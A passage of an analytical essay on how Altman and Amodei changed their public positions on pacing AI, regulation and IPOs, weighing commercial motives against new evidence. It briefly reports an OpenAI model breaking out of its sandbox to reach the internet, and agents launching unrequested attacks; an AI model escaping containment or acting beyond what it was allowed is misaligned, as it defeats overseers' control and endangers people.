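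These steps were a change for Amodei. In January, in "The Adolescence of Technology", he had called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", because authoritarian countries would carry on. In September he still believed they would, but he now thought democracies could slow down by up to the length of the American lead over China. If they slowed down more than that, he thought, Chinese projects would overtake them.

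Amodei hoped that pacing would give alignment researchers "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability. But in his November essay, he wrote that American labs were rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A slowdown within the democracies could therefore provide at most about half of the time he hoped for, unless tighter chip export controls lengthened the lead. The rest would depend on the third step, which is the hardest.

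Amodei also explained why he had not supported a pause earlier. He wrote that the idea "made little sense" in 2023 because nobody could have used the extra time well. The models of that year could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, and he compared studying them for alignment problems to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thought researchers could learn a lot more from current models about what could go wrong.

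This argument is persuasive for alignment research, much of which needs capable models to study, but less so for the other purposes a pause might have served. The 2023 letter called on labs to use the six-month pause to develop shared safety protocols that independent experts would audit. Amodei was now asking for something very similar, with less time to set it up.

### Altman's reasons

Altman said the industry should pace itself to give society time to adapt to increasingly powerful systems. Two days after Amodei's essay, he went further in a series of posts, which *Sam Altman says OpenAI won’t wait for Congress to slow down AI* (Constantin, 2026) summarized. Amodei had asked Washington for an antitrust exemption so the labs could coordinate. Altman welcomed a federal framework with "consistent safety requirements", but wrote that "we do not believe we need to wait" for an exemption or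 a new law before starting.

He argued that the labs' existing policies, including Responsible Scaling Policies like Anthropic's, focused on releasing finished models and neglected what might happen during development. OpenAI had therefore begun writing a safety case, a reasoned argument that a system is safe enough, before any training run it expected to "significantly increase capability". Landymore (2026) reported in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that OpenAI also paused training that month after one of its models broke out of its sandbox, a closed test environment, and reached the internet.

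In May 2025 Altman mainly feared excessive regulation. In September 2026 he was worried about the technology again and willing to slow it down. His views on government had changed less, and he still wanted a single federal framework. A safety case is a much weaker check than the license he had proposed in 2023, because OpenAI writes it about its own models and judges whether the argument is good enough.

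### The two share sales

In September, Altman also ruled out taking OpenAI public in 2026. In a Fortune interview published the same Saturday, he said that an IPO would be "ill-advised" at that point, and that the company had too much safety work to do and would do it better in private hands. Postponing an IPO doesn't by itself slow research, but it spares OpenAI from having to justify expensive safety work to public shareholders.

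Anthropic went ahead with its own IPO. At the time of Amodei's essay, it was considering selling up to $100 billion in shares at a valuation of around $2 trillion, according to Randall. Its annualized revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July, more than seven times the level at the end of 2025. In the 11 months to August, it agreed to spend $517 billion on computing power. These contracts commit Anthropic to paying for a great deal of growth, but they don't prove that it meant to train new models as fast as possible, because it needs much of the computing power to serve its customers.

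AI stocks fell worldwide on the Monday after the essay. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, doubted that the calls for a slowdown would bother investors much, because the companies were not offering to stop buying computing power or training models.

On 18 November, Anthropic priced its shares above the range it had announced, but the resulting valuation was below the reported $2 trillion. It sold the shares at $83 each, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion and raised $81 billion, according to Krudy (2026) in *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*. This was the largest IPO on record. In the video that Anthropic showed to investors, Amodei said that "if we do this right, we can create an age of miracles". He also said that the company had to manage the technology's risks carefully, as Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a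 share, above planned range* (2026) reported. He had talked about both benefits and dangers in September too, but he put the benefits first when addressing investors.

### What Anthropic had done by early December

Eleven days after the shares began trading, Amodei published a second essay. He still thought that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", but he announced several steps Anthropic would take without waiting for anyone else. It had delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted the time mainly to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if the work was not good enough by January.

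As an experiment, Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training each model that advanced the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wanted the law to require every lab to wait 60 to 90 days. Outside evaluators had already started work inside Anthropic.

The essay also went further than Amodei's June proposal. He now wanted the government to be able to block the training and internal use of a dangerous model, not only its release. In passages quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he said that federal law should be a minimum that states could exceed, and that companies should remain liable for harm their carelessness causes even if they comply with it.

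Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. That may be true of Anthropic's position, but the effect on when dangerous AI arrives is probably far smaller. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates the effects for the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate how much a waiting period would delay superintelligence.

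| Measure | Status | Lifland's median estimate | Gould and Bostock's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay of pretraining | Under way at Anthropic | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2 to 3 days later | No estimate |
| 14-day wait before use in capabilities research | Anthropic's experiment | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 weeks later | Superintelligence arrives 37 days later |
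| 60- to 90-day wait | Proposed for every lab by law | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 months later | Superintelligence arrives 126 days later, for a 60-day wait |

The pretraining delay has so little effect in the model because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. A waiting period slows progress more, but researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland thought the figure of 2 to 3 days was a little too low, and all the numbers are uncertain. Both sets of estimates also come from the same model, so their rough agreement is not independent confirmation. Still, the figures would have to be very wrong for Anthropic's measures to produce the delay of a year or two that Amodei had hoped for.

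Lifland considered the essay a step in the right direction but wanted a pause in AI research as soon as possible, followed by a serious attempt to negotiate with China. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, had compared Amodei's first essay to slowing from 90 to 50 kilometers an hour while driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog. After reading the second, he changed the lower speed to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026).

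Others wondered whether the pretraining delay was real. One commenter under StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) suggested that Anthropic might have finished pretraining some models and would have moved its computers to later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a public deception. Investors did not seem to see the delay as a serious loss. Anthropic's shares, which had dipped below $83 the week before, rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement.

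### OpenAI's proposal of 30 November

Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* a few hours after Amodei's second essay. They argued that people's control over their own future was a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety measures and human abilities improved, but a lab would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before passing each one. Altman wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, and that every leading lab should be willing to make the same commitment.

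This was closer to his 2015 blog posts than anything he had told the Senate, because he was again warning about a machine that people could not control. In 2015 he had wanted governments to impose the safeguards, but now he wanted the labs to agree on limits among themselves, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring the limits partly by perplexity, a score that falls as a model gets better at predicting text. The labs would promise not to go below a certain score until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. Pachocki acknowledged several problems, including that scores are hard to compare between labs and don't reflect any gains a model makes after pretraining.

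Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, judged that a limit on pre-training perplexity would help, but less than other ways of pacing. They thought a lab could cheat on the measure, although a number is harder to fudge than a safety case. Downes (2026), in the commentary *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. Because the limit can keep rising, that description is fair unless the labs agree on how good their safeguards must be before they raise it.

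## Do commercial incentives explain the changes?

Commercial incentives explain some of the changes much better than others. They fit Altman's turn against prior approval and Google's decision to drop its weapons pledge, but they fit the warnings of 2026 less clearly. Critics have attributed both reassuring and alarming statements to selfish motives, which makes it hard to say what evidence would count against their explanation.

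### Two attempts at measurement

Most arguments about the leaders' motives rely on selected quotations. In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025) more systematically scored 14 texts by how much each showed an excessive trust in technology to solve social problems. The texts were published between 2017 and 2025 by Altman, Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mustafa Suleyman (by then at Microsoft) and three venture capitalists.

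Pérez-Urbina labeled the texts sentence by sentence. A sentence counts as pro-technology if, for example, it promises a near-utopia or dismisses a concern. It counts as anti-technology if it admits a risk or proposes a remedy that isn't technical. Stronger claims get a weight of 2 and weaker ones a weight of 1, and the totals are per 1,000 words so that long and short texts are comparable. Each text then gets two scores:

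- *Adherence* is the pro total minus the anti total.
- *Balance* is the smaller total divided by the sum of both. It runs from 0 for a completely one-sided text to 0.5 for an even split.

The paper gives the example of a 2,000-word text in which six sentences call technology the driver of progress (weight 2) and four overvalue efficiency (weight 1). Per 1,000 words, that makes 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 8 points. Pro-technology replies to concerns add 2, so the pro-technology total is 10, and the anti-technology total is 5. Adherence is therefore 10 − 5 = 5, and balance is 5 ÷ 15, or about 0.33. The text favors technology but includes some opposing views.

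Five of the seven authors scored as more pro-technology in their later text than in their earlier one, and four of those five also became more one-sided. Altman's score rose sharply within two months. In July 2024 he published "Who will control the future of AI?", an essay in the Washington Post on the contest between democratic and authoritarian AI. It scored as moderately pro-technology. "The Intelligence Age", which he posted on his own site that September, had one of the highest scores. In it he wrote that in the future "everyone's lives can be better than anyone's life is now". Nine days later OpenAI announced that it had raised $6.6 billion.

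Pérez-Urbina warns that two texts published close together may differ because of their audience and purpose rather than a change in the author's convictions. Although the timing looks suspicious, a newspaper essay about geopolitics and a personal essay about prosperity would probably score differently whatever Altman believed.

In 13 of the 14 texts, the author admitted a risk and then managed it, excused it or offered a technical solution. The exception, a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen, admitted no risks. Pérez-Urbina considers this pattern a rhetorical tactic, but nearly everyone who raises a danger also says what should be done about it. The scoring gives 1 anti-technology point for admitting a risk and 2 pro-technology points for proposing a technical remedy. An author who sincerely warned that AI might escape control and then called for alignment research would therefore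 be scored as pro-technology.

The study covers only two texts per author and none by Hassabis, who had written nothing that met its criteria. It leaves out testimony and nearly all other spoken remarks, although Altman and Hassabis made many of their best-known statements aloud. It also ends in early 2025, before the leaders resumed their warnings. Pérez-Urbina attributes the shift to commercial competition, technical breakthroughs and rivalry with China, but infers these causes from what was happening when the texts came out.

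*Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) counted words in 424 articles on OpenAI's website. "Safe" and "safety" appeared 64 times in 2022, 384 times in 2023 and 687 times in 2024, while "ethics" never appeared more than seven times in a year. These are yearly totals, so the increase may reflect OpenAI publishing more. The articles used "safety" for many things, such as product testing and company committees. Wilfley and colleagues regard much of this as ethics-washing, the use of ethical language to protect a reputation.

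Even so, the counts do not fit well with the idea that commercialization made OpenAI stop talking about safety. Its website used the words 322 times in the first seven months of 2025, although Altman did not mention safety in his written testimony that May to a Senate committee that wanted to hear about winning a race.

### Five explanations

Mowshowitz thought Altman was trying to escape regulation. In *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing* (2025), he described Altman's "pivot to jingoism and opposing all meaningful regulation" and said Altman acted as if AI posed no major risks. Altman partly conceded the commercial motive. After telling senators that American companies had to win with their products, he said he was "talking my book a little bit", meaning arguing for what would profit him, but that he really believed it.

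The best reply is that a person can honestly fear bad rules. In March 2025, American states were considering 741 AI bills, according to a think tank count cited in *OpenAI points to China as reason why it should escape copyright rules* (Meyer, 2025). Altman also told the senators that "of course" there had to be some guardrails. But fear of 50 sets of state rules is a reason to want one good federal law, and he did not propose one that would have required developers to do anything specific.

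Others think the warnings are themselves a form of marketing. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, list several ways talk of existential risk helps companies. It makes their products sound powerful, which attracts investors and recruits. It also gives executives a large say in how governments regulate AI, and the resulting rules may burden smaller rivals or apply only to future systems.

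David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump on technology, made this accusation on the night of Amodei's September essay. Berkowitz reported that Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, Sacks wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. Sacks invests in technology companies and opposes a slowdown, so he is not a neutral judge. But he said in advance what he would take as a sign of bad faith, which few other critics have done. Anthropic's six-week delay partly meets his challenge.

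Dave Karpf, who has criticized technology executives' manifestos for years, wrote in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei believes what he says but that his plan is "a series of proposals that all benefit Anthropic". It would make every competitor adopt tests that Anthropic already runs. Karpf also doubted that outside evaluators could stay independent while working inside the company. If they earned a fifth of what the staff around them earned, they would end up applying for jobs there, and if Anthropic's funders matched staff pay, they would have little reason to be strict. He pointed out that banks tolerate on-site supervisors because the government requires it.

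An Associated Press analysis published by ABC News, *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), linked the two companies' warnings to the midterm elections and expected share sales. It reported that the companies seemed to be seeking public favor and trying to set the terms of their own oversight. Anthropic responded that it had been calling for regulation for years, and OpenAI said it had recently paused training of its most advanced models.

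In a more general reply, the philosophy paper *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) argues that stressing extinction would be a risky way for a company to avoid regulation, because it would probably make politicians and the public more worried and lead to more rules. Tobacco and energy companies usually played down the dangers of their products. One of the paper's authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, but the argument does not depend on who makes it. The events of September 2026 support it, since the warnings led to calls for emergency action in Congress and a fall in AI stocks, which would be poor results for advertising. The argument is weaker against Karpf's version, in which a company welcomes regulation as long as it can write the rules.

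Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, thinks existential risk is a comfortable subject for the companies. According to ABC News, she said it draws attention away from surveillance, data centers' effects on the environment, hacking incidents and military AI, where "these systems are already used to kill people". Google's conduct in February 2025 gives her some support, since it announced stronger precautions against AI that escapes human control on the same day it dropped its weapons pledge.

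Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs are possible, but reply that concern about one danger need not reduce concern about another. California's governor signed laws on deepfakes in 2024, the same year he vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk. Shoker's explanation also fits some speeches badly. In 2023 Altman talked to the Senate mostly about present or near-term harms, and Amodei's main example in September 2026 was a hacking incident that had already happened.

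A fourth explanation is that the leaders adapt to whoever is in power. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy analyst whom Mowshowitz quoted, compared Altman's testimony under Biden with his testimony under Trump and asked what had changed. One guess in the same post was that Altman was trying to represent his business and "fit in with the vibes". The explanation fits 2025 well but not 2026, when Altman and Amodei issued their warnings under a president who had called such talk a hoax designed to help China.

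Amodei's own explanation is that the evidence changed in the summer of 2026. The obvious objection is that Anthropic kept building more capable models. On 18 November 2026, the day Anthropic priced its shares, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a statement calling the company "not a safe AI company". Amodei had signed the center's 2023 sentence on extinction. The new statement accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The organizers also pointed out that the company had withdrawn its promise to pause.

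The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark, as well as people who want AI to advance faster. They disagreed widely about the danger, but they all complained that Anthropic's conduct did not match its words. That complaint is fair, but it doesn't show that Amodei is insincere, since he has long argued that a careful company should stay at the front of a race it cannot stop. It does show that his argument is convenient for Anthropic, because it lets the company keep growing however alarmed its leaders become.

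### A theory that forbids nothing

If self-interest explains both Altman's calm in 2025, as a way to keep regulators away, and his alarm in 2026, as a way to advertise his product, then neither tone is evidence for or against that explanation. A statement helps decide between two explanations only if it is more likely under one than the other. Karpf noticed part of this problem when he wrote that nobody can read Amodei's essay neutrally. People who trust Amodei find it responsible, and people who don't see it as more "hucksterdom".

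The view that the leaders are sincere has the same weakness, because they can describe any change of position as learning, as Altman did when he explained his fear of overregulation to the Senate in 2025.

Money may still have an influence. A company might well gain from reassurance in one year and alarm in the next. But anyone who makes this argument has to explain what changed in the company's interests, and why the same change did not affect its competitors in the same way.

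### Cost, lobbying and timing

A statement is harder to dismiss as advertising if it costs the speaker money. Most of the statements on record did not, so they are weak evidence of sincerity. Altman's 2015 posts and 2025 reassurances cost him nothing, and his 2023 request for licensing would have cost OpenAI money only if Congress had acted on it.

OpenAI and Anthropic gave up more in 2026, when OpenAI put off its IPO and both companies delayed some training. But Berkowitz described the likely trade-off as between "historic riches and slightly less historic riches", and Anthropic's share sale went ahead. Karpf thought Amodei was not worried enough to delay going public. Altman did delay, which is hard to square with Karpf's view that Amodei is the more sincere of the two. Altman may have had business reasons to wait, though, since Anthropic was by then ahead of OpenAI commercially.

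Lobbying is a better test, because companies have to say which rules they want. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) draws on documents that TIME obtained from the European Commission under freedom of information rules. In September 2022, OpenAI sent European officials a seven-page paper on the draft AI Act, the European Union's main AI law. The draft would have imposed strict duties, including human oversight, on "high-risk" systems. OpenAI argued that "by itself, GPT-3", the model that preceded ChatGPT, "is not a high-risk system". It also opposed an amendment that would have classified AI as high-risk if its text or images could pass for human work.

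The European Parliament left that amendment out of the version it approved in June 2023. "They got what they asked for", said Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a campaign group. Microsoft and Google had also lobbied for lighter duties on general-purpose AI, so OpenAI's lobbying may not fully explain the omission. OpenAI told TIME that policymakers had asked for its views.

Perrigo contrasted this lobbying with Altman's public calls for regulation, but the two conflict only partly. OpenAI wrote the paper eight months before Altman asked the Senate for licensing, and he wanted licenses for systems that OpenAI had not yet built and that would be much more powerful than GPT-3. But he resisted rules for the systems it was already selling. Within weeks of his testimony, he told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the act, a threat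 he soon withdrew.

California's SB 1047 tested whether OpenAI would accept rules for more powerful systems. The 2024 bill would have required developers of the largest models to adopt plans to prevent catastrophic harm. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called it "the bare minimum for effective regulation" and pointed out that it contained no licensing regime. The bill therefore asked less of OpenAI than the licensing Altman had proposed to the Senate the year before.

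OpenAI opposed California's AI safety bill. In a letter to the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, OpenAI (2024) argued that the federal government should handle risks to national security, that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation, and that a federal framework would help the United States stay ahead of China. Wiener replied that OpenAI's letter did not criticize any provision of the bill, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). OpenAI's preference for federal rules was consistent with Altman's 2023 request for a federal agency. But in March 2025, OpenAI asked the Trump administration to override state AI laws and offered in exchange a "voluntary partnership" between government and industry, as Meyer reported. This was inconsistent with its earlier position, because the federal arrangement it proposed would not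 have been binding.

On 21 August 2024, the same day that OpenAI sent its letter, Anthropic (2024) however told Governor Gavin Newsom that the benefits of SB 1047 "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. Anthropic had earlier offered to support the bill only if legislators amended it, and they adopted many of its changes. Google and Meta had both written to Wiener with concerns, ThePrint reported, and Newsom vetoed the bill.

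Anthropic's support was lukewarm and came late, after the company had helped to weaken the bill. Still, OpenAI and Anthropic were both San Francisco companies selling very similar products, and the law would have covered both, so commercial interest alone should have led them to the same position. Karpf's argument offers a partial explanation for their disagreement, since Anthropic already had a written safety policy and could have complied more cheaply. But OpenAI also had safety procedures, and it did not object to the cost of compliance in its letter.

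Timing is the hardest test to apply, because incentives and evidence often changed together.

| Change of position | Incentives and politics | Evidence about the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Altman drops licensing, 2023 to 2025 | OpenAI needs far more capital; Trump replaces Biden | Models become more capable, and Altman expects AGI soon |
| Google drops its weapons pledge, February 2025 | Governments want more AI; rivalry with China grows | No sign that AI weapons have become safer |
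| Anthropic drops its promise to pause, February 2026 | Keeping it might soon mean stopping for years | Tests can no longer show that the risk is low |
| Altman and Amodei call for pacing, September 2026 | Share sales, elections, pressure from employees | AI speeds up AI research; agents launch unrequested attacks |

In the first three cases, the leaders or their companies loosened a commitment or a demand when the evidence did not justify less caution. Incentives and politics explain these changes better. OpenAI's letter on SB 1047 helps separate these two explanations in its case. The company was already opposing a binding law and citing China more than ten weeks before Trump won the 2024 election, so his victory cannot have started its turn against regulation. His victory may have made it easier for Altman to oppose regulation openly.

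The warnings of September 2026 are harder to explain, because everything in the last row of the table changed within a few months. But OpenAI needed enormous amounts of capital both in 2025, when Altman reassured the public, and in 2026, when he warned it, so that need cannot explain the change. The new evidence might explain it, and so might pressure from employees, voters and Congress, which was partly a reaction to that evidence.
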